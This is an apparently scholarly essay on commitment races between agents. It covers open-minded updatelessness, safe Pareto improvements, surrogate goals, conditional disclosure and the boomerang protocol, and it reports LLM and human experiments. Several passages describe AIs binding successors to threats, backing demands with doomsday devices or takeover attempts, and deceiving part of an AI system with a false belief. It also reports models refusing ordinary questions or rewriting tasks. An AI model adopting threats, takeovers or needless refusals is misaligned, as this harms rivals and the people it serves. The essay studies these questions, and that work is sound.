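An open-minded updateless agent rebuilds its prior, using the probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It doesn't update this prior on what it has observed. It then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

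### The crazy driver

In the game where Bob moves first and perfectly predicts Alice's policy, Alice plans to dare whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. It has never occurred to her that a driver might dare no matter what her policy is. Macé and colleagues call such a driver crazy, though he may be rational. He may have unusual preferences, or he may have committed himself because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of. They also call a driver crazy if he dares because he wrongly predicted that she would swerve.

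Then Alice sees Bob dare and thinks of crazy drivers for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she drives on. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability *p* she should have given to crazy drivers before the game. As before, always daring is worth −10*p* and yielding to a dare is worth −1, so she should yield if *p* is above 1/10.

Here *p* is the prior probability that Bob is crazy, which doesn't take into account that he has just dared. Given that he has dared, the probability may be close to 1, since an ordinary driver who foresaw that Alice would dare would have swerved. An updateful driver would swerve on seeing Bob dare, whatever *p* was. But if Alice is open-minded and her rebuilt prior puts *p* at only 5%, she drives on, even though she is almost sure that they will crash.

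Open-mindedness therefore prevents only some crashes. If 30% of drivers are crazy and Alice's rebuilt prior reflects this, her average payoff is −1, while a closed-minded driver's is −3. If 5% are crazy, both average −0.5.

Reopening commitments could also help two updateless drivers who are about to crash because neither has considered that the other might reason in the same way. If both think of this possibility in time, each will swerve as long as their rebuilt priors give it more than a 2 in 21 chance, as calculated earlier. But if they had already considered it and thought it unlikely, their awareness hasn't grown, so they will still crash.

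### What should the rebuilt prior be?

Alice's decision depends on *p*, but there is no agreed way to set it, and Macé and colleagues leave the method open. In their simplest illustration, Alice divides her probability equally between ordinary and crazy drivers, so *p* is 1/2 and she yields. But if she had distinguished twelve kinds of ordinary driver, an equal split would give crazy drivers only 1/13, and she would drive on. Macé and colleagues think it would be slightly more realistic for her to consider what process shaped the drivers, such as evolution, and what strategies it would tend to produce.

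Philosophers have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so Alice can't use it to work out whether *p* is above 1/10.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that the rule is wrong even for the old possibilities. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and assign a probability of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, which makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative.

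Pettigrew also examines six arguments for the standard way of updating on evidence. Applied to awareness growth, they support different rules, including one that allows any response and one that is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence. Two reasonable drivers could therefore think of crazy drivers at the same moment and end up on opposite sides of the 1/10 threshold.

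### Exploiting an open mind

If *p* is above 1/10, an ordinary driver can foresee that Alice will yield once she thinks of crazy drivers. He can therefore make her think of them by daring. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas her original policy would have got her 0 against him.

Macé and colleagues describe a second version of open-minded updatelessness that prevents this. The agent reconsiders its policy when its awareness grows, unless doing so would let someone exploit it, in which case it keeps a policy it found acceptable before. In this game, that means it always dares. The table shows the results when *p* is 0.2 and includes a third policy that uses chance.

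| What Alice does when a driver dares | Against ordinary drivers (80%) | Against crazy drivers (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dares just over 1 time in 10 | 0 | −1.9 | −0.38 |

By Alice's rebuilt prior, swerving is better on average than daring, but ordinary drivers can exploit her if she swerves and can't if she dares. If those are her only options, she can't have a policy that is both optimal and unexploitable. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can make an agent aware of something that changes which policy is best overall, and the change leaves the agent worse off against that adversary.

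Macé and colleagues prefer the version that is optimal by the rebuilt prior. Alice's average already includes what she loses to exploiters, so if she refused to be exploited no matter what she had to give up, she would be following a policy she considered worse. She would face this choice in practice, because meeting a crazy driver is enough to make her aware of such drivers.

Their example leaves out policies that use chance, which can make the conflict much milder. Suppose ordinary drivers can predict how likely Alice is to dare, but not what she will do on the day. She can then treat them like drivers who wreck their own steering, resisting just often enough that they gain nothing by daring. This is worth about −1.9*p*, which is better than always yielding as long as *p* is below 10/19, or about 53%. Above that, yielding is best and ordinary drivers can exploit her again.

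### Why an open-minded agent might close its mind

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would later choose to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions held. The first is that staying open-minded takes more computation. The second is that the agent expects staying open-minded to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. The third is that others treat a closed-minded agent differently, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

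The last condition is likely to hold in a commitment race. An agent that hasn't thought of crazy drivers may see little harm in closing its mind, because it can't name anything it might need to reconsider. Open-minded agents could therefore still race to become closed-minded.

### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues more generally that an agent following standard updateless decision theory (UDT) may never learn from experience in the way sensible decisions require.

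His first example extends the counterfactual mugging. This time Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have rewarded you with $10,000 on heads, and you pay. The next week, Omega makes the same offer about the same toss and says it will do so every week forever. Judged from your prior, each payment is still worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent keeps paying, at over $5,000 a year, for the sake of a world it has long known isn't real. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish, especially if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

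He later conceded that this example mostly appeals to people who already agree with him, and that his second one is more persuasive. It involves Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone with an updateful policy. Suppose an agent's prior puts a 1% chance on being there and the reward is $1 million. Refusing a single offer from Omega is then worth $10,000, while paying is worth about $4,900. The agent will therefore refuse, even after it becomes obvious that it is on Earth. Similarly, a driver could keep risking crashes to deter a kind of rival she no longer believes exists.

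Lizard World resembles No-mega, the being that rewards people for refusing Omega, but Demski's point is about learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior includes many strange possibilities like Lizard World. A commenter objected that the effects of these possibilities might cancel out, since other worlds could reward the opposite behaviour. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

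Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent judges its policy by the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time, which keeps moving forward. With a lag of 50 weeks, for example, the agent pays Omega for about a year over a single coin toss and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its lagging beliefs never include the latest toss. Demski doesn't insist that every rational agent should satisfy this condition. In a commitment race, a rival who knew about the lag and could wait long enough might outlast it.

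He also suggests treating an agent's possible worlds as if they were bargaining with each other. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will make the offer five times. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of your final wealth in the heads and tails worlds, which here means paying twice. That leaves you with $300 in the tails world and $20,500 in the heads world, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero because you have nothing left in the tails world.

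Demski's main argument for revising a prior is that we don't know exactly which prior we endorse. Imagine that developers want an updateless AI to use the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster if it were wrong. They would want the AI to find out which is right rather than act on a 50–50 mixture forever. Demski argues that people are in the same position as the AI, and should revise their priors as they learn more about which one is correct. Macé and colleagues would also like agents to be able to reconsider commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors.

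One objection to reopening commitments is that an agent that isn't fully updateless has a reason to rewrite itself until it is. In 2024, Demski replied that nobody had proved updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. Demski and colleagues have since proved versions of this, but under assumptions that an agent with poor early beliefs may not satisfy.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the bargaining idea into a specific proposal. The agent treats its hypotheses as parties to a bargain over its policy, and if they can't agree, it does what an updateful agent would do. It therefore expects to do at least as well as an updateful agent under each hypothesis.

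In a single game of Chicken, this rule would make Alice timid. An updateful Alice yields to every dare and gets −1 against both ordinary and crazy drivers. Any policy firm enough to deter ordinary drivers gives her less than −1 against crazy ones, so the possibility that Bob is crazy rules it out. She could stand firm only as part of a larger bargain that made up for this loss elsewhere. Demski also notes that if the agent's values under two hypotheses are exactly opposed, the conflict can prevent it from choosing improvements that would be better under all the others.

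### Does a commitment still work if the agent can reopen it?

A commenter on the original proposal objected that in the usual game of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value because it weakens the commitment. If Alice thinks some rivals may be irrational, she can account for that before she commits by reserving some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. The authors agreed that she should, and that this could make bad commitments less likely, but replied that she would still have to decide what to do when a specific possibility came to mind. They denied that she gives up expected value by yielding, since yielding is the best policy by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

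The commenter also pointed out that a crazy driver is interchangeable with an ordinary one who managed to commit first. The crazy driver dares whatever Alice's policy is, while the ordinary one dares because he expects her to yield, but Alice sees the same thing in both cases. If drivers learn that she will reopen her commitment, more of them will have a reason to commit before she does.

### Updating under another name

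Kokotajlo is suspicious of rebuilt priors. When Bob dares, Alice gets both the idea of crazy drivers and evidence that he is one. To rebuild her prior correctly, she has to keep the idea and set aside the evidence. Kokotajlo doubts that agents can separate what they have observed from what they have worked out as cleanly as this seems to require.

Even if they can, he thinks the race continues as long as agents can influence what others become aware of. An agent could commit to an outlandish threat nobody had considered. The others would notice it and rebuild their priors to include it. They might then conclude that giving in had been the best policy all along.

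The authors replied that an agent exploited in this way is no worse off than if it had been fully aware from the start, because it would have wanted to yield then too. Rivals also have a reason to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know before committing. Kokotajlo answered that one could defend ordinary surrender to threats in the same way, since someone who had known from the start that a threat was coming would also have wanted to give in. The authors clarified that they meant an agent that knew only that crazy rivals were possible, not that it would certainly meet one.

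They think the main benefit of open-mindedness is that it removes a reason to stop thinking. A closed-minded agent may commit with a poor prior because it fears that further thought would weaken its bargaining position. An open-minded agent wants to judge its policy by a better-informed prior, so it has less to fear from new ideas. But this reassures only agents willing to be exploited occasionally.

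Kokotajlo accepted that an agent's rebuilt prior is probably harder to change than its ordinary beliefs. Once Alice has thought of crazy drivers and settled on *p*, seeing another crazy driver doesn't change *p*. A rival can therefore change her policy only with something she hasn't already considered. This gives some protection to an experienced agent, but much less to one that has only just begun to think about its rivals.

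### Deciding what to let in

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto sees open-mindedness as a way of exploring which partial commitments look safest, given what we currently believe. He doesn't think it removes the trade-off between using information and being open to manipulation.

He has also described updateless commitments formally. Let *S* be the set of pieces of information that could affect an agent's decisions. The agent updates on a piece if it would have decided differently had that piece been different. Each updateless commitment corresponds to a subset of *S* that the agent will ignore. An agent that ignores nothing is completely updateful, and one that ignores everything in *S* is completely updateless.

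In Alice's case, suppose *S* contains just two pieces of information: that Bob has dared, and that crazy drivers are possible. An updateful Alice takes both into account, and a closed-minded Alice ignores both. An open-minded Alice ignores Bob's dare but takes the possibility of crazy drivers into account. Soto warns that pieces of information may not be independent, because becoming aware of one can make an agent aware of another. Here, Bob's dare made Alice think of crazy drivers, so it affects her decision even though she meant to ignore it.

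A real agent can't list everything it should ignore, because *S* is infinite and the agent hasn't thought of most of it. It has to commit to a program that decides which information to accept. The program might simply reject any information containing the word "dare", or it might run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning process on each item. The second program is more complex, so its behavior is harder for the agent to predict, and the copy may be influenced by the information it is checking. For Soto, choosing such a program amounts to choosing what counts as awareness growth. The more broadly an agent defines awareness growth, the more updateful the agent is.

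A defender of open-minded updatelessness replied to Soto that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded could harm it, such as a rival who would punish it for doing so, it can include that reason in its prior. Following open-minded updatelessness may then lead it to close its mind. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded is harmful.

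This reply leaves out cases of partial awareness. Soto notes that an agent may have a hunch that a line of thought contains something important without knowing what it is. In a commitment race, an agent might suspect that thinking further would expose it to a threat, which gives it some reason to stop. Soto doubts that refining his formalism would do much to settle such cases, and thinks it would be more useful to look for rough guides to which kinds of information are less dangerous to consider.

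## The case for making early commitments harmless or reversible

An agent that rebuilds its prior may drop a bad commitment. Other proposals let the commitment stand but make a clash less harmful, or delay when it becomes binding. In DiGiovanni's example of such a clash, two AIs contest a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before discovering that the demands add up to 120%.

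Suppose the resource is worth 100 units and the successors go to war if their demands clash. Each is equally likely to win the whole resource, but each loses 80 units by fighting. On average, each ends up with −30, which is worse than the 0 it would get by surrendering everything.

An AI could instead bind its successor to demand 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible demand. But a rival that knew about this exception could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI may prefer to leave the exception out.

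### Bargaining as before, without the war

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can either send an army to claim the desert or yield.

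| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland claims | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the equilibrium where both commissions behave alike, each claims the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out 1 time in 16, and each country gets an average payoff of 0.75.

The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each parliament also tells its commission to treat that outcome as worth −3. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make it the same way, but a harmless dispute replaces the war, which raises each country's average to 1.

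The parliaments need to assume only that a commission never picks an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that it plays two games with the same structure in the same way. They don't need to predict what it will do. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's giving the same one, since a side that sent an unarmed leader would lose to a side that sent an army.

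### Renegotiation

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build SPIs from programs that can read each other's code. In the 60% example, each AI would give its successor a program that demands 60 units by default and has a fallback.

The program first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it can't, the program follows its default. If it can, the program works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the demands are compatible, it keeps that result. If they clash, it compares the two fallbacks, and if they match, it carries out that fallback instead of fighting.

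The fallback might be a simulated war whose result both sides agree to honour. Each AI then expects 50 units instead of −30, although neither has lowered its demand. A fallback can also be much less ambitious. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor they will share. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under their fallback, both attempt a takeover but neither uses the device.

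This works only if the fallbacks match. One AI might propose a simulation in which it has a 70% chance of winning, while the other insists on a coin toss. DiGiovanni and Oesterheld both call this the SPI selection problem, and it resembles the bargaining problem that renegotiation was meant to solve. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting each program list all the outcomes it would accept, with a list that can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome on both lists that they can't both improve on.

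### What renegotiation guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent has reason to use a program that secures a minimum payoff for everyone. Each agent's minimum is its payoff in the Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least.

In the 60% example, AI A's least favourite efficient outcome is to get 0 and hand over all 100 units. Its program can therefore accept any outcome in which B gets 0 and A gets between 0 and 100. None of these gives B more than B would get by conceding everything, so B shouldn't be tempted to provoke a clash to reach them. B's program does the same with the roles reversed. The two sets of acceptable outcomes overlap only where both AIs get 0. They could reach that outcome by leaving the resource unused, which is wasteful but better than −30 each.

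In the standing game of Chicken, the guaranteed minimum is −1, the payoff from yielding to a driver who dares. If each driver averages at least −1, they crash at most 1 time in 19, the same limit as in the earlier games with false beliefs. That is a large improvement for two drivers who would otherwise be certain to crash. But the proof guarantees only this minimum. An agent that expects its rival to accept almost any fallback may list only outcomes that suit itself.

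The agents' beliefs about each other's programs can be wrong. If Alice is certain that Bob always yields, she expects never to need a fallback, so including one seems to make no difference to her. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an agent in this position includes one anyway. An agent who refuses information is harder to help. If Alice won't let even her program read Bob's, her program can't detect that he has offered a fallback.

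The proof also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that each agent must either believe its choice gives almost no evidence about what the others will choose, or ignore any evidence it gives. An updateless agent that expects its rival to reason as it does may meet neither condition. All the agents must also know what each outcome is worth to everyone.

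Verification has to be very thorough, because an agent must be able to check how a rival's program would have responded to programs other than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent can't tell whether the rival is demanding more because a fallback is available. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that rely on promises that are easier to check, because anyone watching the game can tell whether a player has broken them. One example is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions.

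The most doubtful assumption is that a rival won't punish an agent for offering the fallback. The original argument was that punishment would be pointless because the fallback gives the rival nothing it could want to exploit. In *Update for readers*, one of the researchers concedes that a criticism by Lukas Finnveden makes this argument "pretty questionable". If agent A offers its fallback unconditionally, its rival B has less to lose from a clash and can bargain harder. The suggested repair is for A to offer the fallback only if B doesn't respond by bargaining harder. The researcher thought this was promising but wasn't very confident in it.

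### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives an AI something extra to care about, so that others can threaten that instead of what the AI's owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead and is as likely as before to get its way. But if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

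In the 60% example, suppose B backs its demand by threatening an attack in which A would lose 80 units and B would lose 20. Before bargaining begins, A builds its successor to fear B wasting 19 units of B's own resources as much as it fears the attack. B then prefers to threaten the waste, because that threat works equally well and B would lose 19 units instead of 20 by carrying it out. If A's successor refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing instead of 80 units.

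If both AIs adopt surrogate goals and then clash, each wastes 19 units. Without surrogate goals, each would have spent 20 units attacking and suffered 80 units of damage. Unlike an AI that refuses every threat, one with a surrogate goal doesn't make its rival worse off. Its owner also doesn't have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

If the rival doubts that the AI cares about the surrogate, the rival will go back to the original threat. The owner could discourage this by making the AI less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but that could backfire if the rival never noticed the surrogate goal.

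### When cheaper conflict encourages higher demands

An SPI improves the outcome of any given set of strategies, but agents who expect that improvement may choose different strategies. For example, if a clash leads to a simulated war worth 50 units to each side, an AI that would have asked for 40 units might as well ask for 60.

In the earlier version of Chicken, each driver had one chance to bind. Suppose an agreed fallback reduces the loss when both bind. If neither binds, they still average −10/19.

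| Each driver's loss if both bind | Chance that each binds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | −0.55 |
| 5 | 11.6% | −0.58 |
| 2 | 34.5% | −0.69 |
| 1 | 100% | −1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | −0.5 |

Reducing the loss from 10 to 5, 2 or 1 makes both drivers worse off, because they bind more often. They gain only if the loss falls below about 0.55. The guaranteed minimum of −1 is therefore weak protection, because it limits the loss when both drivers would have bound anyway but may also lead drivers to bind when they otherwise would not.

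This is why agents may refuse to take part in an SPI with a rival whose demands depend on the SPI. DiGiovanni describes two conditions they might impose. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

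An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B takes part in the SPI, but chose that figure because it expected B to take part. If B stays out and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110% and the two go to war with no fallback. Had A known that B would stay out, it would have demanded only 50%, and they would have split the resource equally.

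When agents choose their programs independently, the renegotiation programs described above satisfy participation independence because each keeps its default demand whatever the other does. This property and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough to make agents prefer using an SPI. The argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less settled, but a driver who satisfied it would commit no more often than before, so any reduction in the damage would be a gain.

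### Revealing and learning facts on agreed terms

Renegotiation and surrogate goals only limit the damage from not learning. In the 60% example, both AIs still choose their demands in ignorance, and their programs search for an alternative to conflict afterwards. Other proposals try to make it safe to share information before anyone fights.

Conditional commitments, in which each agent's action depends on the other's program, can allow cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. For example, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can't be exploited by one that defects. But conditional commitments aren't enough when agents disagree about which deal is best. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each could submit a program that proposes its owner's favourite time but accepts another if the other program will accept nothing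 else. If each assistant expects the other to submit this flexible program, both will submit programs that accept only their own owner's favourite time, and the meeting won't happen.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends such commitments to private facts. In its example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. For instance, suppose North and South dispute territory worth 100 units, and each loses the equivalent of 20 units in a war, whoever wins. South wins 30% of the time if it is weak and 70% if it is strong, so fighting is worth 10 to a weak South and 50 to a strong one.

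If North thinks there is a 20% chance that South is strong, its best offer is 10. A weak South accepts, leaving North with 90, while a strong South fights, leaving North with 10. North averages 74, more than the 50 it would keep by making an offer that a strong South would also accept.

A strong South could avoid the war by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, and North could then make a surprise attack that would leave South 15 units worse off. North would still offer 50 units, so South would end up with 35, which is less than it expects from fighting. South therefore keeps the inspectors out and the two countries fight, even though both would do better under a peaceful deal that gave South more than 50 units and less than 90.

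With conditional disclosure, South can bind itself to admit the inspectors only if North has bound itself not to attack and to offer a strong South 60. South then gets 60 instead of 50, and North keeps 40 instead of 10. If North hasn't made these commitments, it learns nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it without revealing their secrets to it. There are usually many such outcomes, so the parties can still disagree about which to aim for. If South insists on 60 and North on 55, they may fight even though they could share everything safely.

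An AI that shows a rival its program could also reveal the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both AIs in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other but can report only what each has committed to do. The box deletes its contents if either copy tries to report anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for this.

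Conditional disclosure makes it safe for South to let North learn something, but it doesn't protect an agent that fears how it will react to learning of a rival's commitment. Bob is happy for Alice to see him throw out his steering wheel, so he would set no conditions on showing her.

### Commitments that come back

The boomerang protocol deals more directly with commitments made at the same time. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international registry, but each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, during which the agent can withdraw it. The name comes from a variation on the game of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back and gives the driver one last chance to catch it.

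If two commitments clash, the agent that published second may make its decision depend on what the first agent decides, but the first normally may not make its decision depend on the second's. In the 60% example, suppose A publishes its demand a second before B does. B learns during the delay that A was first and files the decision "if A keeps its demand, I withdraw mine". A keeps its demand and gets 60 units, and B settles for 40.

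An agent might try to win by announcing early that it will never withdraw. To prevent this, agents submit their decisions scrambled and reveal them only after the delay. Anyone who learns a decision before then can cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the first agent offer to withdraw in return for a better deal, so that the two agents aren't stuck with a poor outcome chosen in haste.

Under this protocol, each agent can see what the other has done before it is bound, so learning can prevent the war instead of only reducing its damage. Learning is still unwelcome to B, which gets 20 units less than A because it was a second late. Agents therefore still have a reason to publish as early as possible, but the loser of the race yields instead of fighting. B could still refuse to withdraw, either in the hope that A will lose its nerve or to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

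The biggest weakness is that agents could commit outside the system. If A binds itself permanently this way, B will see this during its own delay and have a strong reason to withdraw. The protocol therefore needs outside commitments to be harder to make or less credible. That might happen if everyone already used the same system, but agents who are good at making ruthless commitments would have little reason to join. An agent could also tell everyone its decision and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the delay ended.

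### Which measures come first?

Agents may also race over the order in which they adopt these measures. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason not to demand too much. If its owner sets the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make the threats harmless, the owner has less reason to keep them modest.

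Foreknowledge independence is meant to rule this out. DiGiovanni connects it with Vojtěch Kovařík's main objection to surrogate goals, which is that people usually describe them as additions to a bargaining problem that is already fixed. This is unrealistic because people who expect to use a surrogate goal may act differently for years beforehand. Oesterheld has made a similar point about someone who plans to hand over his resources to an AI in 20 years. If he trains his AI systems differently in the meantime because he expects a surrogate goal to protect him, his rivals may already face a tougher opponent by the time he adopts the goal.

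One reply is to adopt the surrogate goal early and leave all later bargaining decisions to the AI that has it. Rivals could then check that the AI's goals had changed, which may be easier than checking how it would have behaved in other circumstances. A race to do this would also be less dangerous than a race to make demands, because two AIs can both adopt surrogate goals early without causing the clash that results when both demand 60%.

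The timing of renegotiation is less clear. An agent that moves first might hope to influence the others by announcing its program, which breaks the assumption that all the agents choose independently. If SPIs are harder to agree on when one side moves first, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to use one. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument for renegotiation doesn't depend on simultaneous choice, but says this needs more precise checking.

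Agents might also insist on different SPIs, so some of the original bargaining problem remains. In the 60% example, A may want a simulated war that it has a 70% chance of winning, and B may want a coin toss. The guaranteed minimum reduces the harm from this disagreement, because if they can agree on nothing else, both get 0 instead of going to war. Each is then 50 units worse off than with the coin toss, instead of 80.

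Oesterheld has raised a different difficulty. Even if an SPI is better than some default, an agent might prefer a third strategy, such as refusing every threat. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond by designing renegotiation so that an agent can add it to any program, including one that refuses threats.

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs even if nobody prepares for them, but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

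### Surrogate goals in language models

In their April 2026 experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats against a surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

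They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** Instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
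- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This is the same procedure, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters in the three-step method because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. The deciding model never learns about the surrogate goal and responds to a threat that nobody made, so the method protects the owner by giving part of the system a false belief.

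The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario and measured the squared difference between how often a model gave in to ordinary threats before the change and how often it gave in to surrogate threats after it. Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left only 55 usable scenarios for its three-step results.

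A surrogate goal should affect only how an AI responds to threats. An agent told to care about money being burned might also campaign against art installations that burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

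The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers favoured the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

Some models initially never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers adjusted the instructions to correct both problems. The fine-tuning dated from April 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared.

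The experiments covered only the target's side of the bargain. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat, and neither side could respond to less damaging conflict by raising its demands. The targets could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response would be if a rival burned money instead.

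## What people and AI models do when they can commit early

The surrogate-goal experiments tested only how a target responds to a threat. In other experiments, people or AI models chose whether to refuse information, commit or threaten. None of the experiments was a full commitment race, but each included part of one.

### Do people refuse information to gain leverage?

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people would choose not to see information that could be used against them. In their game, a proposer and a responder divide 100 points. The proposer demands a share first, then the responder does. If the two demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

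A responder who sees a demand for 99 gets the most by asking for the remaining point. A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the same of the responder, should therefore demand at least 99. But if the responder has visibly bound herself not to look, a high demand can't influence her. The players are then in effect choosing at the same time, and 50 each is the obvious division. The responder's ignorance protects her, as Alice's does when she wears dark glasses to stop others from pushing her around.

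The researchers ran four versions of the game in Copenhagen in 2006, with 254 participants. Each participant kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner.

| Version | Participants | How often responders refused to look |
|---|---|---|
| Responder decides first, and the proposer is told | 72 | 71% |
| Responder decides first, but the proposer is not told | 44 | 18% |
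| Responder decides after the proposer has made a demand | 64 | 11% |
| Responder always sees the demand | 74 | – |

In the first version, fewer than 40% of responders refused to look in the opening round, but more than 85% refused towards the end. Responders were more likely to refuse if refusing had earned them more in earlier rounds. Poulsen and Roos conclude in the published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010), that people learn to refuse "only after substantial time". In the second and third versions, where refusing couldn't influence the proposer, most people looked from the start.

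People may find it harder to learn the value of committing in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms could choose their output early or late. Choosing early was always better, but many participants waited and were slow to change.

Responders who visibly refused to look at the demand averaged 46.3 points, while those who looked averaged 31.2. Because responders chose which group they were in, it is fairer to compare everyone in each version. In the version where responders could visibly refuse, they averaged about 42 points, including the rounds in which they looked, and proposers averaged about 46. In the version where responders always saw the demand, they averaged 34.6 and proposers averaged 48.9. The option to refuse therefore raised responders' average by about 7 points and lowered proposers'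 by only about 3, because fewer pairs ended up with nothing.

Proposers lost so little because greedy demands had never paid well. Many responders who saw a large demand asked for more than was left, so both players got nothing. The figures below come from the version in which responders always saw the demand. The last column shows how often a responder who thought 50 each was fair could accept the demand under Mikhail Samin's policy, which makes unfair demands unprofitable.

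| Proposer's demand | Responders who left room for it | Proposer's average | Limit under Samin's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 78% | 51 | 77% |
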